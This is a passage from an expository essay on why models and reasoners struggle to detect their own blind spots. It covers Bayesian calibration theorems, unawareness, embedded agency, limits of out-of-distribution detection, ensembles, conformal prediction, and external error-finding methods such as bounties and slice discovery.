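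The forecaster gets this guarantee by giving up prediction. Foster and Hart prefer the word "backcasting", because the method keeps the past record calibrated and involves no view about tomorrow. Someone who knows nothing about the weather could use it just as well, so the calibrated record shows no more insight than that of a forecaster who repeats the base rate every morning.

Good calibration also takes time. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that the error of such methods generally shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes about four times as long. And the random draw must stay secret until the weather is settled, or Nature could use Oakes's trick again. Forecasters can avoid secrecy if they accept a weaker kind of calibration, which pools days with nearly equal forecasts, such as 69.9%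 and 70%. Foster and Hart show that a method without randomness can always achieve this, even if Nature sees each forecast before settling the weather.

Foster and Vohra's result shows that a forecaster can always keep a calibrated record, but the methods that guarantee this do not test whether the forecaster's model of the weather is right. The result therefore does not solve the Bayesian's problem.

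### Is certainty of success a kind of arrogance?

Oakes's argument needed only one bad sequence for each prior. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) asked how common such failures are and what a Bayesian must believe about them.

In one of Belot's examples, a Bayesian sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. The digits might record, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is nearer the planet's centre. Nobody in the example is sure whether the moon's motion is chaotic. No finite stretch of digits can settle whether the string is periodic. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared, some continuation would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least 50% and another would lower it below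 50%.

An opponent who chooses the digits can keep a Bayesian with any open-minded prior from ever settling on an answer. The opponent adds digits that raise the probability to 50% or more, then digits that lower it again, and repeats this forever.

Belot proves that the strings on which an open-minded Bayesian never settles down are typical, meaning that all other strings form a negligible set. Mathematicians explain "negligible" with a game in which two players take turns adding a block of digits to a string. A set of strings is negligible if the second player can keep the finished string out of it, whatever the first player does. Here, the second player can add digits on every turn that make the Bayesian change their mind twice, so the strings on which the Bayesian eventually settles down are negligible. Yet standard theorems about Bayesian learning show that the Bayesian's own prior gives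 the failures a total probability of zero.

Belot objects to Bayesians' certainty that they will succeed, rather than to their failures, since every open-minded method fails on typical strings. A sensible person could pick the best prior available and still think it might fail, but Bayesian theory does not allow this. In Belot's words, it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". He makes the same objection about calibration, because every Bayesian forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences and certain that this won't happen.

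In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) replied that the certainty comes from an optional assumption called countable additivity. It requires that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Some Bayesians require this only for finitely many possibilities, and they can doubt that their opinions will reach the truth.

Elga's example is a Bayesian who thinks a coin is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In any finite run, the first kind behaves like a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, but over its infinite future the frequency of heads is 90%. The second kind does the reverse. If the long-run frequency is really 10%, the tosses will eventually show about 10% heads, and the Bayesian will become convinced that the long-run frequency is 90%. Elga considers this prior humble because the Bayesian can foresee such failures.

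Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) disagree in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. At every stage, this Bayesian is certain that the coin's behaviour will change only later, and so remains confident that the tosses so far point to the right answer. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021) add that someone becoming certain of a falsehood cannot distinguish this from becoming certain of a truth. They do not consider this modest, and it is hard to see how such a prior would help anyone find their own errors.

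Cisewski and colleagues also reject Belot's standard for what is typical. By that standard, the strings in which the frequency of heads settles down are negligible, and in a typical string the frequency swings forever between almost 0% and almost 100%. Someone who gave every negligible set a probability of zero would have to be certain of these swings, and no evidence could change their mind. This is a strong objection to using Belot's standard as a measure of humility. It doesn't affect Dawid's theorem, which doesn't use the idea of a typical string.

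Cisewski and colleagues propose an alternative test of modesty, asking whether people with different opinions would come to agree as they share more evidence. They rely on David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem that if two Bayesians agree about which events have a probability of zero, each is certain that their opinions will merge.

Shared evidence can remove differences between people's priors, but it leaves their shared framework untested, so it can't remove an error that all of them make. Suppose two people toss a fair coin, but both assume it lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. They start with different odds on those two possibilities. After 10,000 tosses they will usually agree almost completely, and they will both be wrong. The networks that Jiménez and colleagues trained agreed on the wrong curve in much the same way.

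### Why a reasoner can't represent a missing idea

The coin forecaster could at least understand the words "fair coin". A reasoner who is unaware of a possibility does not have it in mind at all. Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each a complete description of one way things might be. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of all states with rain. A person knows an event if it holds in every state they consider possible.

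Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that such models have no room for unawareness. Their proof uses four assumptions about a person and any event E:

- **Plausibility:** if she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it.
- **KU introspection:** she never knows that she is unaware of E. Anyone who can think "I am unaware of melanoma" is aware of melanoma.
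- **AU introspection:** if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** she knows whatever holds in every state, such as that it will either rain or not rain.

Suppose she is unaware of E in some state, and let U be the event that she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is unaware of U. By plausibility, applied to U, she does not know that she does not know U. But by KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U, so by necessitation she knows that she does not know U. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of anything.

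Replacing necessitation with a different assumption also gives an odd result. Suppose instead that if she knows an event, she also knows whatever follows from it. The same steps then show that if she is unaware of anything, she does not know even the event that holds in every state. Knowing any other event would mean knowing that one too, so she knows nothing at all.

Someone whose knowledge fits this kind of model can be unsure which state is the real one, but must have a concept of every event in the model. The skin clinic's two-label classifier has a similar problem in practice. Under KU introspection, a person can still know that there is something they are unaware of. The clinic's staff can therefore warn users that the two labels may be incomplete, even if they don't know which disease is missing.

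Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that the theorem does not rule out these models. The proof applies the assumptions in every state, including states that are possible only in the person's mind. If the assumptions have to hold only in states that could be real, the contradiction disappears. The person might fail to rule out an impossible state in which she knows about her own unawareness, and then she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. Fritz and Lederman also distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may be unsuitable for only one of them. Such distinctions matter because a doctor who forgets to consider a disease is in a different position from one who has never heard of it.

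Their objection weakens the theorem as a general claim about models of knowledge. But the classifier's problem doesn't depend on the theorem, because it arises from its designers giving it no third label.

### Reasoners inside the world they model

The theorems so far assume a reasoner who can store and calculate anything. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines what changes when the reasoner is part of the world. It contrasts a video game player, who is outside the game and could in principle hold a perfect model of it, with a robot made of the same material as its surroundings, which has to reason about the world using only a small part of it.

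A system with n bits of memory can be in only 2^n different states. The world contains that memory and much else, so it can be in far more states. The system must therefore respond in the same way to some situations that differ, and it cannot check whether the differences matter.

A system's model of itself runs into the same limit. A program can contain its complete source code, and programmers have written programs that print their own text. But a program can't use a full record of everything in its memory at a given moment, because that record would fill the whole memory and leave no room for anything that used it. Self-prediction has a limit too. If a system could always work out its next choice in advance, it could follow a rule to do the opposite and make the prediction wrong, as in Oakes's trick with the weather.

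Demski and Garrabrant also emphasise that the truth may lie outside the reasoner's hypothesis class. If the class includes the truth, a Bayesian can't go on making bad forecasts forever. For example, if the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand, the Bayesian's overall forecasts give any record at least a thousandth of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it, however long the record grows. The person who excluded the fair coin has no such guarantee. After 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, their forecasts have given the record less than 10^−240 times the probability that a fair coin gives it, and the gap keeps growing. An embedded reasoner usually can't include the exact truth, because a full description of the world would have to fit inside the reasoner.

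More computing power does not remove every difficulty. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computation. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can simulate, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so AIXI cannot model itself. It also assumes that nothing in the world can alter its reasoning.

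Until recently, researchers mostly asserted that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent without proving it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to define these failures precisely and prove they occur. They focus on a version of AIXI that predicts both its own actions and its observations as if a program had produced them. But its actual actions come from a different calculation, which may not match any program in its hypothesis class.

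In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also have agents predict their own actions, but they aim to build a theory in which self-prediction works. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they are uncertain about, and the idealised versions can form consistent predictions of one another. An incomplete self-model is therefore not necessarily a problem for every ideal reasoner. But the idealised agents start from a prior that no computer can calculate exactly, so a real system could only approximate them.

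### Which results apply to real systems

The theorems of Dawid and Belot concern ideal reasoners, which assign probabilities to every possible future and update perfectly. Belot's theorem also requires endless sequences. No trained network meets these conditions. Dawid pointed out that the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users adopt it tentatively and change it when its predictions go wrong. Kadavath and colleagues similarly corrected a chatbot's overconfidence with a single adjustment, which they could do because they had the right answers and no commitment to the chatbot's probabilities.

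Oakes's argument applies to real systems that forecast without randomness. An opponent can defeat such a system by running a copy of it, then making the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. This takes barely more computation than the forecast itself. If the forecaster is a computer program, the process that defeats it can be one too, so no such program can forecast every computable sequence well. A program may never meet a sequence that defeats it, but it is most likely to do so where people or other programs react to its forecasts. The limits on memory and self-modelling, however, apply to every finite system, whatever its surroundings.

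A system can still find particular faults in itself. The coin forecaster's preferred hypothesis predicts about 6,667 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 47. A program could easily detect that a result of 5,050 heads is more than 30 standard deviations away, even if it had never considered a fair coin. It would only need instructions to run that check and to distrust its own probabilities if they failed.

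Someone still has to choose the checks, and a poor choice can miss a large error. Dawid discusses a forecaster who treats each day's weather as a toss of the same coin, whose bias is unknown. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of the days after rain and only 20% of the days after dry weather. The forecasts will settle near 50% and pass an ordinary calibration test, but they will fail badly if tested only on days that follow rain. The forecaster has all the data for this second test but no reason within the coin model to run it, because in that model yesterday's rain makes no difference once the bias is known.

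## The case that a model cannot flag what its training left out

A program could catch the coin forecaster's mistake because it received the results of the tosses. A classifier in use seldom gets such feedback. The skin clinic may learn whether the classifier was right about a photograph from a biopsy weeks later, or may never learn. When the classifier assesses a photograph, any warning has to be based on that photograph alone, which the classifier can process only through features it learned from other photographs.

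Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection attempts to flag inputs that come from a source other than the training distribution. A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score suggests that the input is OOD. Many detectors compute the score from the classifier itself. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas cannot fix this approach, because the scores do not measure whether an input is OOD.

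### What the scores measure

The simplest detectors flag an image when the classifier's highest probability is low. That probability reflects how easily the classifier can choose among the labels it knows, and the choice can be easy even when none of them fits. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane because it shares a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

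Li and colleagues tested such scores on 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed without an alarm, an average of more than 60% of the foreign images passed too. The scores were also poor at separating foreign images from familiar photographs of several objects, for which uncertainty is justified because more than one label fits.

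Some of the unwarranted confidence comes from the form of the model. A linear classifier divides inputs with a straight boundary, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary, however far away the nearest training example is. If the logarithm of the odds equals the distance, an input at distance 1 gets a confidence of 73% and one at distance 5 gets 99.3%. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) compares linear classifiers with quadratic ones, which allow a curved boundary. Given the same training data and the same input far from it, the linear classifiers assign a label with fairly high certainty and the quadratic ones do not. The reported uncertainty therefore depends on which models the designer allowed, as well as on the data.

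Other detectors measure how unusual an input's features are. A common choice, the Mahalanobis distance, is the distance from those features to the average for the nearest known category. It gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot.

Li and colleagues trained a network to label photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did barely better than guessing. Its AUROC, which measures how well its scores separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, was 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell the two apart.

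To test whether a better formula could tell familiar images from foreign ones, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both. They gave it the correct labels, which no real detector has. They call this classifier an oracle and treat its error as the minimum for any method that uses the same features. Even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on the hardest set of foreign images. The minimum is approximate, because the oracle could draw only flat boundaries and a more flexible classifier might do better. But every practical method they tried did worse than the oracle.

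Much of that remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the features that best separated a particular set of foreign images improved detection by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which foreign images to expect.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that how well a detector flags something missing from a skin classifier's training data can depend on its colour. They trained classifiers on photographs without ink marks and tested whether detectors would flag photographs that had them. The AUROC of one detector, the Mahalanobis method, was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, than for black ink. The title refers to an experiment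 in which people counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues tried 40 detection methods across seven tests, and most had similar trouble with marks that differed in colour from the object the classifier had learned to examine. The researchers think the larger drops in performance occur because training images vary a lot in colour, so methods like the Mahalanobis distance discount an odd colour. Removing the colour-sensitive features reduced the problem for several methods. But the researchers analysed those features using images that contained the marks, and a developer has no such images for a mark that nobody expected.

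Wider training can supply some of the missing features. Li and colleagues accept that training on many categories generally improves detection, and a network that had learned to separate cats from dogs would probably do much better on their test. They are more doubtful about adding a category for "anything else". They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

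A defender of the scores can also question whether recognising foreign inputs is the right goal. Li and colleagues tested a language classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the usual threshold, its scores failed to flag more than 95% of examples from a different collection. But that collection poses the same kind of question with the same three possible answers, so a confident answer may well be right. Li and colleagues agree that users often want a system to cope with mild changes in its data. When they trained an image classifier to be unsure about foreign images, it lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones.

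A score that predicts errors is therefore useful even if it doesn't indicate where an input came from. This defence holds for a familiar animal in an unfamiliar style, but not for the dogs, because every label the network could give them was wrong.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

If one model's confidence is unreliable, an ensemble, or group of models, might do better, because disagreement among its members can reveal epistemic uncertainty. But the networks that Jiménez and colleagues trained on an artificial curve agreed on the same error. The researchers explain this with a standard result in statistics. For a model that predicts a number,

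expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same input. Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the average prediction of models trained the same way. Variance is how much those models' predictions differ from one another.

Suppose the skin clinic trains five models to predict how many days a biopsy wound takes to heal. None of its training records concern wounds on the lower legs of elderly patients, which take 20 days to heal on average, with a variance of 4. For one such patient, the models predict 14, 15, 15, 15 and 16 days. Their average is 15, so the bias is 5 days, or 25 when squared. The variance of the five predictions is only 0.4. If they are typical of models trained this way, the expected squared error of one of them is 4 + 25 + 0.4 = 29.4, and only the 0.4 shows up as disagreement between the models.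 Because their predictions differ by two days at most, the clinic would have no reason to suspect an error of five.

If the training data included such patients and the models still got them wrong, the bias would appear as noise, as it did on the artificial curve. A model that estimates noise would then give these patients a variance near 29 instead of 4, so the margin of error would at least be wide. When the training data contain no such patients, nothing raises the noise estimate, and both estimates can be small.

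An ensemble can underestimate the variance too. Its members usually learn from the same data and differ only in random training choices, such as their starting parameters. Jiménez and colleagues compared an ensemble with 200 networks trained on 20 separate samples of data. The ensemble's members disagreed less than those networks did, because their disagreement didn't include the variation that comes from collecting different data. The researchers recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. On this advice, an answer needs checking even when the ensemble's members agree.

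Disagreement between models does reveal one important kind of problem, called underspecification. A training task is underspecified if many different models do equally well on ordinary test data, so that chance decides which one the developer gets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes sets of models that differed only in their random starting points. Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary tests but varied more when the conditions changed, for example when photographs of the retina came from a type of camera absent from the training data. Comparing several models on the new photographs would reveal this problem, but testing one model on ordinary data would not. Comparison would not expose the error in the clinic's five healing-time models, because their shared training data pushed them all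 towards the same wrong answer.

More training data of the familiar kind can make a model worse at detecting foreign inputs. Epistemic uncertainty about the known task shrinks as the training data grow. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty therefore cannot measure whether an input is foreign, because foreign inputs would still exist however large the training set became. They tested a Bayesian method, which keeps a range of plausible parameters instead of one best set, on images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a single ordinary network.

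Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, blame this problem on using a single probability distribution to express ignorance. They note that the usual 1 in 52 chance of drawing the ace of spades assumes a complete standard deck. For an unknown deck, they would use a set of distributions, called a credal set, which allows a range of probabilities such as 0% to 10%. They want models to start from this kind of ignorance and narrow the range only as far as the evidence justifies.

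In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Manchingal and colleagues report that four models of this general type detected foreign images better than two ensemble methods and two Bayesian ones. That is good evidence that how a model represents uncertainty matters. Some of the foreign images were easy to detect, though, such as photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. If a network computes the same features for a dog as for a cat, it will produce the same credal set for both. A model that gives ranges of probabilities for only "mole" and "melanoma" also cannot assign any probability to basal cell carcinoma, just as a model that gives single probabilities for those two cannot. This gap is much like the one in the theorem on unawareness.

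### Calibration after a shift

A classifier's percentages can be wrong for new data even when all its labels are right for that data. Suppose that 10% of the clinic's lesions are melanomas and that its classifier is perfectly calibrated there. A specialist hospital then starts to use it on patients of whom 50% have melanoma. Each of the two diseases looks the same in both places. When the classifier outputs 20% for a photograph, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 4 at the clinic. Before anyone looks at a photograph, the odds are 1 to 9 at the clinic and 1 to 1 at the hospital. The right odds for the same photograph at the hospital are therefore nine times as high, or 9 to 4, which is a probability of 69%, but no single photograph contains any sign that melanoma is more common there.

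The hospital can correct this if it knows its own rate of melanoma, which it can also estimate from the classifier's outputs over many patients. Both methods assume that each disease looks the same in the two places. If the cameras or skin types differ, that assumption would fail, and the hospital would need photographs with confirmed diagnoses.

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues ran the best-known test of calibration under shift in 2019, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared several methods for estimating uncertainty on photographs blurred or otherwise degraded in steps, and on other kinds of data. As the images got worse, confidence fell less than accuracy. One method applied a single adjustment to all probabilities, fitted on data from the training source, much like the correction Kadavath and colleagues used on a chatbot. It worked well on ordinary images and much less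 well on degraded ones. Ensembles generally did best, but their calibration also worsened as the shift grew.

That result made ensembles a standard recommendation, and it still supports using them for shifts such as blur, where members lose the signal in different ways. It does not apply to errors that all members share.

### What the theorems rule out

Experiments can show only that existing detectors fail. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any detector could succeed. They consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples and must then separate familiar inputs from foreign ones. They call detection learnable if, given enough examples, the algorithm comes as close as desired to the best detector available to it. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and foreign sources under consideration,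 at a rate known in advance.

If any pair of familiar and foreign sources is possible, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available detectors separate familiar from foreign in the same way. This is because the sources can overlap. When both can produce the same photograph, the best decision about it depends on how often foreign photographs arrive, and familiar examples do not show this.

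Fang and colleagues then assumed that the two sources never overlap. Detection still is not learnable if three conditions hold:

- For any given input, at least one of the available detectors rejects it.
- The detectors can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar.
- The set of available detectors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that counts how many inputs the detectors can sort in every possible way.

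Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions when the number of possible inputs is infinite. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but it isn't enough for detection because the training data contain no foreign examples from which to learn the boundary.

Detection becomes learnable when the number of possible inputs is finite and the available detectors are flexible enough. The number of possible digital photographs is technically finite, but for colour images of 100 by 100 pixels it has more than 72,000 digits. A detector that accepted only exact copies of its training images would satisfy the definition of learnability in the long run but would be useless to a clinic. Fang and colleagues also prove more practical results. For example, with a limited number of familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can do nearly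 as well as possible on the familiar data and on every foreign source at once. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic because detectors do well on many standard tests. They used a weaker definition of learnability that does not require the number of training examples to be known in advance. An algorithm may keep drawing examples until it has enough, and the number it needs can depend on the unknown source.

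Suppose a developer knows that every foreign input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any new input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. If the developer also knows a limit on how widely the familiar inputs spread, they can state in advance how many examples are needed. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for sources whose probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next. They also cover familiar inputs that fill a region without holes or dents, provided the inputs are not concentrated at its edge.

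Their reply also strengthens one of the negative results. If the developer knows only that the two sources do not overlap, detection remains impossible even under the weaker definition and with no limit on the detector's flexibility. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many familiar sources, and an input that one of them could produce might be foreign under another. If one input in ten is foreign, a detector that accepts everything has an error rate of 10%, and Garov and Chaudhuri's bound means that no algorithm can guarantee an average error rate below 9% for every such pair of sources. The same argument disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect detector exists.

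The two papers largely agree on the mathematics but differ on whether real data satisfy the helpful assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri think the success of practical detectors suggests that real data often do, and that familiar and foreign inputs may lie far apart in the features of a suitably trained network. Li and colleagues' dogs are a case where the two kinds of input did not lie far apart. A developer could instead measure the distance between photographs, but lighting and background can make two photographs of cats differ more than a photograph of a cat differs from one of a dog. Familiar examples cannot confirm a value of τ either, because τ describes inputs the developer has not seen.

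A detector might instead learn from the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Suppose a tenth of the photographs arriving at the clinic suddenly have a blue tint. The clinic may have new lamps, or the blue photographs may show a disease outside the classifier's labels, and the stream of photographs could be identical in both cases. If the detector may falsely flag no more than 5% of familiar photographs, it can flag at most half of the blue ones, since all of them might be familiar. If they did show such a disease, it would then miss at least half of them. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves more generally that any method without labels needs some assumption to separate the two cases, although someone at the clinic could check the lamps.

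### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the problem of recognising foreign inputs. It gives each prediction an interval that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. Jiménez and colleagues note that this guarantee holds for any model and any amount of data.

Suppose the clinic wants intervals that contain the true healing time for 90% of patients. It applies one of its models to 99 past patients whose records it kept out of training, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring whether each prediction was too high or too low. The 90th error is 4 days. When the model predicts 15 days for a new patient, the clinic reports an interval of 11 to 19 days.

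The proof is a counting argument that assumes the 99 patients and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. The interval contains the true healing time whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds even for a poor model, because its larger errors on the 99 patients make the intervals wider.

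This 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 patients that the clinic might have used, and for any one set the true figure could easily be 87% or 93%. It is also an average over all kinds of patients. If 90% of the patients are under 70 and the intervals are right for 95% of them, the intervals could be right for only 45% of the older patients, because 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. The older patients would be in a blind spot even though the guarantee was valid. The clinic could calibrate each age group separately and get 90% in both, but it can do this only for groups it has thought of and has enough records for.

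A shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If the clinic begins to treat many patients with diabetes, whose wounds tend to heal more slowly, a new patient's error is more likely to be among the largest and the 90% coverage no longer holds. The clinic still reports intervals of 4 days either side. This supports Manchingal and colleagues' description of conformal prediction as mainly a treatment of aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues regard it as a complement to estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

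Statisticians can adapt the method to a known shift by giving more weight to past patients of the kinds that are now more common. This can restore the guarantee if each kind of patient still heals as before. But if none of the 99 past patients had diabetes, statisticians have no diabetic patients to give more weight to.

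## The case for finding the limits from outside

Before the clinic can correct its intervals for patients with diabetes, someone has to suspect that diabetes matters and collect the records, because the model can do neither. Advocates of outside testing expect most blind spots to be found this way, by testers who bring something the system lacks, such as new cases, confirmed answers, a different kind of model or a hunch about where the system will fail.

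Routine checks tend to miss confident errors. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes how a system may ask a person to verify a photograph when it is unsure of the subject, but not when it is sure. A confident wrong answer therefore goes unchecked.

### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and when the classifier passes such a page as harmless, the company rarely finds out. Suppose the classifier is right about 95% of pages of either kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses one of them. An inspector would have to read all 20,000 pages to find that one missed page.

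The researchers instead paid people to look for errors. Workers on an online job marketplace earned one cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Trusted reviewers decided who was right. The first designs worked badly because workers mostly sent in harmless pages the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted the classifier was wrong. The researchers then set a separate task for each type of error and made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

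With the final design, the hate-speech classifier misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These figures overstate the workers' advantage, because workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting a page and could discard the pages it got right. The severity of the errors is better evidence. In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, while most errors in the random sample were near misses.

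Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether these errors were isolated cases. A new model trained on the workers' finds learned to tell the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, so the errors had a pattern. The same model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, which means each method had found faults that the other mostly missed.

Workers paid a bounty for finding errors will find only those they think to look for and can recognise. A bounty also can't measure how often an error occurs in ordinary use, because the workers choose the cases. It works much better for web pages, which anyone can read and judge, than for photographs of skin, because the public would not know which moles were melanomas.

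Later researchers automated part of the search. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides the inputs into groups and focuses its checks on those where confident errors are most concentrated. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* returns to using people, challenging workers with simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions.

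### Searching for groups of errors

A model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays may learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. It then often misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening. Comparing error rates for patients with and without drains would expose the problem, but hospital data usually don't record who had one. Researchers have therefore built methods that search for groups, or "slices", where a model often fails, without knowing in advance what defines them.

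*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a second network to turn both images and phrases into lists of numbers, so that an image and a fitting description get similar lists. It then groups images that have similar lists and on which the classifier makes similar errors, and describes each group with the phrase whose list fits it best. Each of 1,235 test cases, drawn from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, contained a group on which the classifier was known to fail. Domino found that group in 36% of the cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

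The method needs confirmed answers for every image it searches, and it can't find a slice that is absent from those images. It also fails if the second network gives nearly the same numbers to X-rays with and without a drain.

A search for a model's blind spots can mislead even when it finds real errors. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that is right about 90% of images of zebras with people. A search for errors might return only the other 10%, and the user would wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on every such image. In a real model, nobody can count the failures a search has missed, because nobody has the full list.

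Plumb and colleagues therefore trained models with known failures. They generated pictures of simple shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain combinations in the training data, such as every picture with both a square and a circle. They could then count exactly how many of these groups a method missed and how many false ones it reported, though only for artificial failures. They define a blindspot as a group of inputs that have something recognisable in common and a much higher error rate. The model need not be confident about those inputs, so some of the blindspots that these methods find would be less dangerous, because low confidence already gives a warning.

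More recent work extends the search to models that generate text or images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for narrow kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for searching only a fixed collection of data. It writes its own prompts for image generators, so it can test combinations that no collection contains, but the number of possible prompts is vast and each image takes time to produce. *CB-SLICE* (2026) studies classifiers instead. It explains their failures using a list of human concepts and leaves cases where the list is incomplete or missing to future work.

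A wide search will also find patterns that are due to chance. If an auditor tests 41 properties that have nothing to do with a model's errors, about two of them will look significant at the usual 5% level. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a safeguard called JANUS. It starts from a list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates of questions with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the questions, which destroys any real connection with the errors, and uses the differences that remain to set a threshold. A pattern that passes must appear again, with a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in questions that JANUS set aside at the start.

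The researchers tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's language model. In a test they designed, the model had to find a code by following links between tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when the last part of the search took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. JANUS confirmed six patterns, five of which were versions of this link between lookups and errors. On samples from two public question sets, it tested 7 and 41 properties and confirmed none, although the model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on one set and 59 of 115 on the other.

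That result is weak evidence that the errors have no pattern. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. To be confirmed 80% of the time, a difference had to be about 36 points with the smaller list of properties and 46 with the longer one. Sample size is a problem for any method. An auditor who tests a single property, chosen in advance, needs nearly 400 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50%. Repantis and colleagues found that JANUS had no advantage over standard statistical tests, which confirmed up to the same six patterns and also found nothing in the public sets.

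### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

Slice discovery works on errors that have already occurred in testing. A company may test a chatbot on 1,000 queries and then release it to answer billions, so a failure that never occurred in the test can still happen many times after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from queries that have not yet caused any.

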